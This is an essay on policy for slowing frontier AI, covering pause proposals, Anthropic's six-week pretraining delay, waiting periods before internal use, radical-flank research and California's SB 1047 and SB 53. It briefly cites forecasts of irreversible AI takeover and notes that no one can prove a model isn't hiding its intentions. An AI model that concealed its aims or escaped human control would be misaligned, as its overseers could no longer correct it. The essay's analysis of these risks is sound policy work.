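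*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) gives an example with three goods, X, Y and Z, that all cost the same to make. Consumers do best when none of the goods is taxed. If Y has a 100 per cent tax that nobody can repeal, people buy too little Y and too much X and Z. A tax on Z would push some of their spending back towards Y, but it would also distort their choice between Z and X. In Lipsey's model, the best tax on Z is about 26 per cent, and repealing any tax on Z of less than 61 per cent makes consumers worse off while the tax on Y remains.

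*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem's mathematics beyond economics, including to the choice of moral and political principles. But the theorem shows only that we can't assume half-measures help, not that they do harm. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who know very little should follow the ideal rules anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that more realistic assumptions don't favour any policy in general. Advocates therefore have to assess each half-measure individually.

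An ideal pause would cover every country capable of frontier training, last only until safety research had caught up, and stop dangerous research while letting useful research continue. These conditions affect one another. Extending a worldwide pause by a year gives safety researchers more time, but if only the United States pauses, the extra year may mostly help Chinese companies take the lead.

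Critics such as Nora Belrose, who wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expect the pauses we could actually get to do harm. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding is less sure, but he doubts that any realistic pause would clearly do good overall. Part of his doubt applies even to an ideal pause, because people who keep control of AI could also use it to cause enormous suffering. He considers campaigning for a pause reasonable but thinks other work is probably more valuable.

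### One country stops

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which a government puts the chance of human extinction at 50 per cent if its own country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. He uses these numbers to argue that each country may have good reason to hold back as long as the other does. On the same numbers, however, a pause by one country could backfire, because the risk is between 50 and 60 per cent if both race, depending on who wins, and 60 per cent if only the government's own country stops.

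This result depends on the ten-point gap, and each government is likely to overrate how careful it is. Without the gap, stopping alone would not make extinction more likely, though it would still let the rival shape what came afterwards. Carlsmith adds that two racers may be more dangerous than one, because each has its own chance of losing control. A country that dropped out would then remove one source of danger.

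Carlsmith still thinks that people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones and would have weaker models and algorithms to steal. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and about 40 per cent if the United States alone imposes strict limits on risk while staying ahead of China. Its forecasters stress that they are highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

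On these numbers, adopting half of the proposal helps a great deal, but only while the American lead lasts. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American pause could use that lead to make time for safety work, but a pause longer than the lead would let Chinese companies get ahead.

### The limits end too soon

Opponents of a short pause often say that it would create an overhang, meaning progress that companies could make very quickly once governments allowed it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training causes a later rush only if the cap ends suddenly or companies evade it, and they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

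A company that missed a year of training runs and revenue would be unlikely to catch up fully. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and they use revenue from current models to pay for future ones. The company could not simply buy a model ten times larger and use it well. No one knows how much of the lost ground it could recover, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a close comparison.

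A pause can defeat its own purpose even if companies only partly catch up afterward. The blogger felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that safety work is most productive shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can experiment on models similar to the ones that worry them. Suppose this stage would begin in 24 months and last for 12. A six-month pause today would move its start to month 30. If companies make up three months of lost ground during the stage, it ends at month 39 instead of month 42. The danger then arrives three months later than it would without the pause, but researchers get nine months of their most useful time instead of 12.

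For that reason, felipecalerof prefers a slowdown that lasts through the critical stage to a brief halt before it. But nobody knows when the critical stage will begin. An early pause could also help with preparations that don't require studying advanced models, such as building chip-monitoring equipment, even if it did little for alignment research.

AI Impacts advises anyone who proposes a cap to decide in advance what will follow it. A cap might end because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government. A cap that rises gradually, or gives way to compulsory safety tests, would avoid most of the rush.

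Some critics predict that a pause would lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress, instead of a rush. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that this would "probably" happen because AI progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would break and nobody could easily restart. We can reasonably be unsure which outcome would follow, but we shouldn't count the full harm of both against a pause. Companies could rush only if they kept their funding, chips and staff, and in that case there would be no winter.

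### The limits never end

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down some of its nuclear reactors for three months, then made the shutdown part of a plan to abandon nuclear energy. But scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. An AI pause looks more like the German case if it lasts until someone proves that advanced AI is safe, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions.

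The cost of waiting includes the people who die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded that they would gain from a delay of a few years at most. The trade-off is easy to write down. Let R be the chance that superintelligence kills us if someone builds it now, R′ the chance if someone builds it a year later, and b the chance that we die during that year from something it would have prevented. If surviving to see a safe superintelligence is all that matters, waiting a year is better when

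(1 − b) × (1 − R′) > 1 − R.

Suppose R is 20 per cent. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so Carlsmith sets b at 0.75 per cent, and waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 19.4 per cent. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5 per cent for b, the risk would have to fall to 17.9 per cent. For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent, so almost any progress on safety would justify waiting a year.

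Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily make enough progress each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. A pause might therefore do good in its first five years but harm by its thirtieth, even if AI still posed some risk. This is a problem for proposals that set a very high standard for resuming development, like MIRI's draft treaty, and a bigger one for Sanders and Casar's permanent ban. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Someone who agrees could still support the ban, but would have to count on a later Congress to repeal it.

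A decades-long ban would also be very hard to enforce, because algorithms keep improving. Using a rate of improvement close to MIRI's, Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a hundredth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow the improvement by leaving fewer people and chips to work on algorithms. To stop it completely, governments would have to watch researchers worldwide, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance more frightening than anything needed to monitor chips.

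A complete pause can be more dangerous than a partial one. A national regulator can approve AI models without building any, but a neutral body could not easily do the same for the United States and China, because each would suspect the inspectors of passing its secrets to the other. Carlsmith worries that governments would solve this problem by merging their projects or letting one country enforce the rules through military dominance, either of which would give a few people enormous power. An advocate who shares this worry may prefer a few years of limits on computing power to a permanent worldwide ban, even if both were available.

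### Some research continues

Carlsmith thinks the best use of the time gained by a pause is alignment research on real AI systems, much of it carried out by AI. A law that stopped all research would waste much of that time, but exempting safety research would tempt companies to relabel their other work as safety research.

The AI Futures Project suggests one way round this. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would also have to publish nearly all of the safety research, including the code, so a company that disguised other work as safety research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Even so, the project assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing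 power would, so the exemption would in effect double the computing power devoted to making models more capable.

A law that stops only the big training runs leaves a larger gap. According to felipecalerof, the final run that produces a model takes only about 10 per cent of the computing power a company uses for research and development. The rest goes to other work, such as experiments on how to build a better model. A company barred from starting its next big run can carry on with nearly everything else.

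### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has tried this kind of partial restraint itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

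Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait.

The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The waiting periods do more:

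| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from very wide ranges. Those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. Those for the shorter wait assume that it stays in force while AI is taking over AI research. The model assumes that all other research continues during the six-week delay, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the delay's effect.

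The results also depend on a forecast of very rapid progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. If AI speeds up research less than they expect, keeping new models out of research will also delay progress less. The AI Futures Project considers this a merit, because people who doubt the forecast would have little reason to object to the rule.

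Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Their results extend Lifland's but don't confirm them independently, because any error in the model would affect both.

### Why the two kinds of delay differ

Six weeks without pretraining achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers keep testing ideas with the models and chips they already have, and they can use what they learn when the run starts in January. The new model arrives late, but it is better than the one they would have trained in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the use of new models rather than their training, partly to avoid this build-up of better algorithms.

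A waiting period slows the research itself, because the company has to keep using its old model to design the next generation even though it already has a new one. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays accumulate, and the later milestone in the table moves further than the earlier one. The comparison with the six-week delay is therefore uneven, since Anthropic postponed one run and the modelled waiting periods recur.

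The accumulated delay is still smaller than it first appears. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a simple estimate that assumes six more generations of models remain before people lose control. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days if all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half of that because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

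Häggström finds even 84 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Lifland is more positive, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and valuing the practice it would give, though he wants a much longer wait. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested nine months.

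Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because the delay may use up a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The modelling also doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If the company makes the model's weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. This limit would share some of the weaknesses of delayed pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it good but less useful than other kinds of pacing. Companies could manipulate the measure, and Pachocki acknowledges that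 it misses progress made after pretraining.

### Does half of it still help?

Advocates can sort proposals before they campaign by asking what would happen if each were only partly adopted, as long as they specify what would be cut. Legislators can apply a measure to fewer countries, companies or activities, shorten how long it lasts, or make it less strict. A proposal may still work after one of these changes but not after another.

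A waiting period is still useful if it is shortened. In Gould and Bostock's results, cutting the wait from 60 days to 14 removes 77 per cent of the waiting but only 71 per cent of the delay to superintelligence. Covering fewer companies weakens the proposal more, because a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't.

A legislature that weakened a limit on computing power for research would also still get some of the benefit, because such limits lose their effect gradually. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, though the model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software alone. Another estimate, which allows for automated research, is that a company with a tenth of the computing power would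 advance about six times more slowly.

Mandatory testing would still work fairly well if only partly adopted. A law that covered only some frontier developers would still catch some dangerous models. It would also slow those developers much less than a halt to development would, so their competitors would gain less.

The value of an international halt depends much more on what legislators remove. A halt in only one country helps for as long as that country's lead lasts and may do harm afterwards. A six-month halt with nothing to follow it may leave researchers with less time when they need it most. But Carlsmith, despite the dangers he lists, thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. A halt of two or three years, followed by a slowly rising ceiling, would keep much of the proposal's value. Campaigners for a halt should therefore care at least as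 much about how it ends as about how long it lasts.

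## How a radical proposal affects moderate ones

Many campaigners for a halt would accept a milder measure, and some hope that asking for a halt will make that measure easier to pass. Their critics expect the campaign to make it harder. The effect of promoting one proposal on the chances of others is called its spillover. This is the Δq in the expected-value formula, and in the invented example its sign determined whether the campaign was worth running.

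A radical demand could help a modest law by making it look reasonable in comparison, giving campaigners something to concede, or getting people to discuss a subject they used to avoid. But it could also make everyone who worries about AI look foolish, or provoke opponents who then fight the modest law too.

### What Overton meant by the window

Advocates who expect a radical demand to help often say that it will shift the Overton window. The idea comes from Joseph Overton, a senior vice-president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain why anyone should pay for research on policies that no politician would yet support. He ordered the possible policies on a subject from more government control to less, and pointed out that politicians could safely back only some of them. The Mackinac Center's *Lehman talks Overton* defines the window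 as the range of policies that are politically realistic at a particular time. After Overton died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman built a presentation around the idea, and Lehman recalls that he and his colleagues named it after him.

In this original version, the public sets the limits and politicians stay inside them. Advocates move the window by persuading the public, which can take decades. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* gives the example of drunk driving. After a long campaign, all 50 American states have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular. Lehman's *The Overton Window* stresses that people outside the legislature can shift the window this way.

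Later users turned Overton's description into a tactic: demanding something outrageous so that a lesser demand looks reasonable. *Beautiful Trouble*, a handbook for activists, advised Americans who wanted a public health insurance option to promote campaigners for single-payer, under which the government insures everyone. Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, which draws on an interview with Lehman, calls this reading of Overton a misconception.

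Matthew Yglesias, an American political journalist, attacks the tactic in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*. He accepts that an absurdly large drink on a cinema's menu makes the medium look sensible, and that Joe Biden's 2020 health plan seemed moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer. But he thinks Sanders helped because single-payer is a reasonable policy that other countries already have. "Abolish the police" lacked that advantage, and in his view it made Democratic leaders avoid police reform altogether. He also argues that Donald Trump's rhetoric on immigration drove support for immigration to a record high instead of making milder restrictions attractive.

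These outcomes all had other causes too, so they are weak evidence about radical demands in general. The distinction is still useful for AI. Campaigners who think a pause is necessary and argue for it are doing what Overton had in mind. Someone who wants only mandatory testing, but calls for a ban to make testing look moderate, is using the later tactic and hiding their real opinion.

### Does an extreme option make others look moderate?

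Gabor Simonovits, a political scientist then at New York University, tested the comparison effect in a set of survey experiments published in 2017. About 4,000 people took part, according to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*. They read moderate liberal and conservative proposals on immigration, welfare, abortion or the minimum wage, and some also read an extreme proposal. On the federal minimum wage, the moderate proposals were to raise it to $10.10 an hour or keep it at $7.25. The extreme ones were to raise it to $15.10 or cut it to $5.10.

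When Simonovits added an extreme proposal, people rated the moderate proposal on the same side as more centrist and became more likely to prefer it. For example, adding a proposal for a $15.10 minimum wage increased support for one of $10.10. The effects were fairly small, and he found no evidence that people changed their own position on the issue.

This experiment is more relevant to AI governance than most of the research, because Simonovits varied the demands rather than the behavior of the people making them. But his participants never heard from an opponent. In a real campaign, an opponent would have told them that $10.10 was the first step towards $15.10, just as opponents of AI regulation can describe mandatory testing as the first step towards a ban.

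*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examines the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. The researchers tested demands and tactics separately, recruiting 1,116 people for an experiment on animal rights and 1,656 for one on climate change. Each participant read about one group, then about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone.

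In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

| What participants read about first | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
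|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by an average of 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment and 3.8 points in the climate experiment. Both effects are small. In the climate experiment, there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who had not.

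Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. A campaign for a pause bill most resembles the second row, since it combines a drastic demand with lawful methods. In the climate experiment, support was 1.8 points higher in that row than in the first, but each version had only about 400 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The real effect might be a gain of a few points or a small loss.

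The group that made the radical demand lost a lot of support itself. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it called for a complete end to eating animals, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more to moderate allies because people trust what activists do more than what they write in a mission statement. They also warn that their method favoured a comparison effect, since participants read about both groups within minutes of each other. People who hear about a radical group and a moderate one months apart may remember only that both belong to the same movement. Opponents can encourage this by treating the two groups as one.

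The comparison effect also works only if the audience finds the radical demand extreme. Polls have put American support for a pause at around two-thirds, so most voters apparently don't find it extreme. It is mainly legislators, officials and company executives who consider it radical, but these experiments tested the general public. A senator's staff may well react differently, since they have to consider who will be angry as well as what sounds reasonable.

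### What radical tactics do

Most other experiments test tactics. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six that Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump. When activists did things that people considered harmful or highly disruptive, people identified less with the cause. Moderate groups could still gain, because someone who dislikes the radicals can prefer the moderates.

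In the largest experiment, extreme protests did not benefit a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how 8,001 French citizens reacted to descriptions of a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger losses.

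A study of a real protest found a more favourable result. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, analysed surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the campaign. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. Exposure to the protest was not randomised, so whatever made some people notice Just Stop Oil may also have made them think better of Friends of the Earth. Simpson also worked on the 2022 experiments, so the two favourable results do not come from entirely separate teams.

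*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. Among 485 people who read about a British campaign for sustainable food at a university, the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, it reduced support for the radicals instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists without reducing support for climate action.

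The idea of a radical flank effect comes from the American civil rights movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, and Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radicals can help moderates. Donating costs money, unlike answering a survey. However, the whole movement was becoming more prominent in those years, which may also have affected donations. Simpson and colleagues also note that radicals may turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already gaining ground, which would reverse cause and effect.

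Radical tactics usually cost the activists who use them some support. Whether they help moderate allies is much less certain, and the benefits researchers have measured in experiments have been small. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) still describes the effectiveness of such tactics as uncertain. The bills by Sobel and by Sanders and Casar went through ordinary legislative channels, so this research has little bearing on them. It would matter more if some campaigners began blocking roads or damaging data centres.

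### Asking for more and then backing down

A negotiator who starts with a high demand and then lowers it is relying on more than comparison. In 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published experiments in which researchers asked people on a university campus in Arizona to take a group of young offenders on a trip to the zoo. When this was the only request, 83 per cent of people refused, according to *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. The researchers first asked other people to spend two hours a week with young offenders for at least two years. After refusing that, about half agreed to the zoo trip.

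Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment and found compliance rates similar to those of 45 years earlier. They approached 410 people in Cologne (SPSP, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*). Some heard another small request before the one about the zoo. They agreed to the zoo request less often than people who had first refused the large request, so asking twice is not enough to produce the effect.

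Cialdini's explanation is reciprocity. The person who asks for less appears to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. This implies that the same person must make both requests, and in another of the 1975 experiments the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller one. A coalition that asked Congress for a pause and then accepted mandatory testing might benefit from this obligation. PauseAI could not create it for Anthropic by asking for a pause before Anthropic asked for testing. Campaigners who say they will never accept less than a ban can't use it either, because they have ruled out making a concession.

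Legislators are also harder to influence than students on campus. They know lobbyists ask for more than they expect to get, and Harvard's Program on Negotiation warns that the technique may work less well once people notice it. AI companies can also lobby against both the large request and the small one, whereas nobody was campaigning against the zoo trip.

In Slow Boring, Yglesias describes a kind of bargaining that works in legislatures. The sponsor of a housing bill introduces an ambitious text, other members raise objections, and a weaker version passes. He thinks this happens because the other members accept that more housing is needed, and that they wouldn't bargain at all if they thought the idea was stupid. A pause bill could lead to a compromise in this way if enough legislators already believed that frontier AI was dangerous, but it would have much less effect on those who considered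 the danger imaginary.

### Making it easier to speak

Some people hide an opinion because they think their colleagues would ridicule it. If several legislators privately fear AI, each one's silence helps convince the others that nobody else is worried. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when a few people speak up, many others may quickly follow. The evidence for these cascades is largely historical, though, and for AI it is hard to separate the influence of campaigners from that of rapidly improving models.

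A call for a pause encourages worried legislators to speak up by making their concern seem normal. This partly conflicts with the comparison effect, because the call can make mandatory testing look mild only while a pause still seems extreme. A campaign can't rely on both effects with the same audience for long.

Public warnings may get people to discuss the dangers of AI without campaigners first having to demand something radical, such as a ban. Some people who dislike calls for drastic action think that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, did a great deal of good when he left Google in 2023 and spoke publicly about the dangers. They say the same of a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that many leading researchers signed that year. Neither warning asked governments for a particular drastic measure.

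*Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* describes one way moderates can hurt radicals. Someone who wants to discredit a proposal can introduce a milder alternative, which makes the original look extreme. Amodei's call for pacing may have had this effect on the pause, whatever he intended. Once the heads of leading companies had endorsed a slower pace, a politician could take the danger seriously and still dismiss a pause as going too far. But Amodei's support also made it more respectable to discuss slowing AI at all, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

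### The argument among AI advocates

People who work on AI policy in Washington have disagreed about radical demands for years, largely on the basis of their own experience. Some argue that small wins accumulate, because a modest law does some good and also leaves behind officials, legal powers and expertise that make the next step smaller. They point to farm lobbyists, who have secured enormous subsidies by quietly making friends with everyone.

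In 2024, supporters of an incremental approach could cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. An office now had the authority to collect this information, and expanding that office later would be easier than creating one from nothing. These supporters feared that radical demands would work against such progress. Busy officials judge many proposals by whether the people behind them seem credible, so one wild idea can damage the credibility of everyone who appears to be on the same side.

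The best-known example is a 2023 Time article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that governments enforcing a worldwide halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A supporter of small wins later reported that people in Washington regularly brought up "bombing data centres". Sometimes the comparison seemed to make another proposal sound more reasonable, as radicals hope, but at other times people used it as evidence that those who fear AI are extreme or don't understand politics, which is what moderates worry about.

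Defenders of bold demands argue that policymakers mind poor preparation far more than radical ideas. One advocate asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings or made a meeting a waste of time. None mentioned radical ideas. The closest complaint was about visitors who couldn't understand why their proposal was stuck, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval.

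This evidence is useful but limited. It leaves out officials who refused to meet campaigners because the proposal sounded absurd, and those who did meet them may just have been polite. Supporters of small wins also point out that radical proposals are harder to prepare. An adviser can explain a small amendment to export-control law in one meeting, while a new agency to license training runs needs money, staff, legal powers and the support of several committees. This gives a campaigner with a radical proposal many more chances to look uninformed.

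The two sides also disagree about what Congress is likely to pass. Defenders of bold demands say that Congress now passes few laws, which tend to be large. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues gives them some support, since most of the policy changes it recorded were significant. But legislators can attach a modest proposal to a larger bill, as they did with the solar tax credit.

Biden's executive order on AI is a poor example of lasting progress because it has since been revoked. Small wins can build on one another only if later governments keep them. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo, though also harder to pass.

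Even supporters of small wins accept that a 2 per cent chance of an adequate policy may be better than modest laws if there is no time to build on them. In 2024, they thought five years would be long enough, since advocates could win something that year and something more in 2026, and be in a stronger position by 2029. A series of modest laws is still a reasonable preference for someone who expects slower progress, but there is less reason to wait for one if the AI Futures Project's much shorter timeline is right.

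### Good policy, bad politics?

Another criticism is that a pause might be good policy but is bad politics. It compares AI campaigners with opponents of new housing in Britain, who rarely say that they want to stop housebuilding. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, for example, doesn't mention that aim in its name. Yet its campaigns in the 1940s helped to shape a planning system that requires builders to get permission and often imposes onerous conditions.

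On this view, AI campaigners should ask for independent safety audits, published risk assessments and compensation for people who lose their jobs. Companies would have to show that a new model was safe before releasing it. Campaigners would get much of what they wanted without defending an unpopular halt.

Polls partly support this advice. Researchers who used more neutral wording than YouGov found that 51 per cent of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. When they asked whether the government should regulate AI much as it regulates food and medicines, 70 per cent said yes and 21 per cent said no. Regulation was clearly more popular, but a pause had too much support to be the public-relations disaster that the argument suggests.

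The comparison with housing has weaknesses too. Campaigners against genetically modified crops and nuclear power openly opposed those technologies and still had considerable success. Construction companies are also much weaker than AI companies, and housing policy doesn't raise fears of losing a race to China. If AI is a harder problem for these reasons, it may need a stronger message, though that message could fail for the same reasons.

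Rules on release, like Anthropic's testing scheme, also fail to cover models that a company uses only internally. Campaigners could demand audits before training instead, but companies' lobbyists would certainly notice that having to prove a model safe before training it is close to a pause.

### California's two bills

OpenAI and other large AI companies opposed even a fairly moderate bill, California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, and it covered only very large and expensive models. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, follow a published safety plan, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. It would not have paused frontier training. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

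Some supporters of a pause concluded that moderation gains them nothing. If companies attack a modest bill as though it threatened the whole industry, campaigners have less reason to tone down their demands. The episode also weakens the argument that a radical demand will rouse opponents, because these opponents were already fighting the modest bill. A call for a ban could still make them spend more, but only the opposition it adds counts against it.

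Wiener succeeded the next year with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law left out the earlier bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it. That the same governor signed a narrower bill from the same senator is good evidence that asking for less can work, though the law Wiener won also does less.

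The sequence resembles Cialdini's experiment. Wiener made a large request, Newsom refused, and Wiener returned with a smaller one. If the refusal made Newsom more willing to sign SB 53, then SB 1047 achieved something despite the veto, and a campaigner who had started with SB 53 might have ended up with less. However, Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts for advice, which SB 53 drew on, and AI models had become more capable. Either change could have made the second bill easier to sign.

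Calls for a pause probably don't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law, because they began before Wiener introduced the first bill and continued after Newsom signed the second. The calls may have helped or harmed both bills, but the different outcomes are easier to explain by what each bill required of companies.

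## Whether moral duties depend on what is likely

SB 53 became law without the compulsory audits that Wiener had asked for in SB 1047. That shows what Newsom was willing to sign, but California may still have had a duty to require the audits. Many people assume that nobody can have a duty to adopt a measure that has almost no chance of being adopted, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, critics can defeat the moral case for a pause just by predicting that governments will never agree to one.

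### Unwilling or unable

Philosophers summarise the assumption as "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something they can't do. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2020) accepts this for the sake of argument but thinks people misuse it. He writes that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. So the fact that people won't do something doesn't show that they are unable to do it.

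Estlund's main example is Bill, who is so selfish and lazy that he can't bring himself to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he would manage it easily if he tried. It would be silly for him to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty. If Nina, Kim and then everyone else alive gave the same excuse, each would deserve the same answer, so a bad motive doesn't cancel a duty even if all human beings share it. A senator who believes that a pause is necessary but won't risk an election over it is in much the same position as Bill, even if the other 99 senators feel the same way.

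Estlund defends standards for judging whether a society is just. He says he is not defending practical proposals, which have to reflect how people tend to behave. His argument is a reply to critics who say that governments have no duty to pause because they never will, but it is not a reason to spend money campaigning for a pause.

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that some people who can't bring themselves to act really are unable to. Estlund counts people as able to do whatever they would tend to achieve if they tried and didn't give up, while Wiens counts them as able only if they would tend to succeed after repeated attempts in good faith. He imagines Maggie, who lives under a ruthless dictator. A sustained protest by 2 per cent of the population would bring him down, but his subjects don't know this. Maggie is typical of the most committed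 2 per cent. She repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or her closest friend that she wants to organise a protest, but each time she stops because she fears they are informers. Wiens concludes that her society is unable to build a democracy, and so has no duty to.

A president who sincerely wanted a pause but lost his nerve whenever he thought about China cheating would have an excuse like Maggie's. But the excuse only works for people who have honestly tried, and Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, has not tried.

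Estlund doubts that failing after an honest effort shows that someone was unable to succeed. *Reply to Wiens* (2015) describes Janna, who rightly believes that she must keep her investments out of apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoes tens of thousands of dollars, and then gives in. If this happened repeatedly, Wiens would have to say that she was unable to keep her money out and therefore had no duty to, which is hard to believe. An AI company that promised not to train a larger model, lost customers to its rivals for a year and then broke its promise would have the same weak excuse. Estlund adds that if people gave in to cruelty only after a sincere struggle, Wiens would have to accept that justice doesn't forbid cruelty. Wiens concedes that he would need a further argument to avoid this conclusion.

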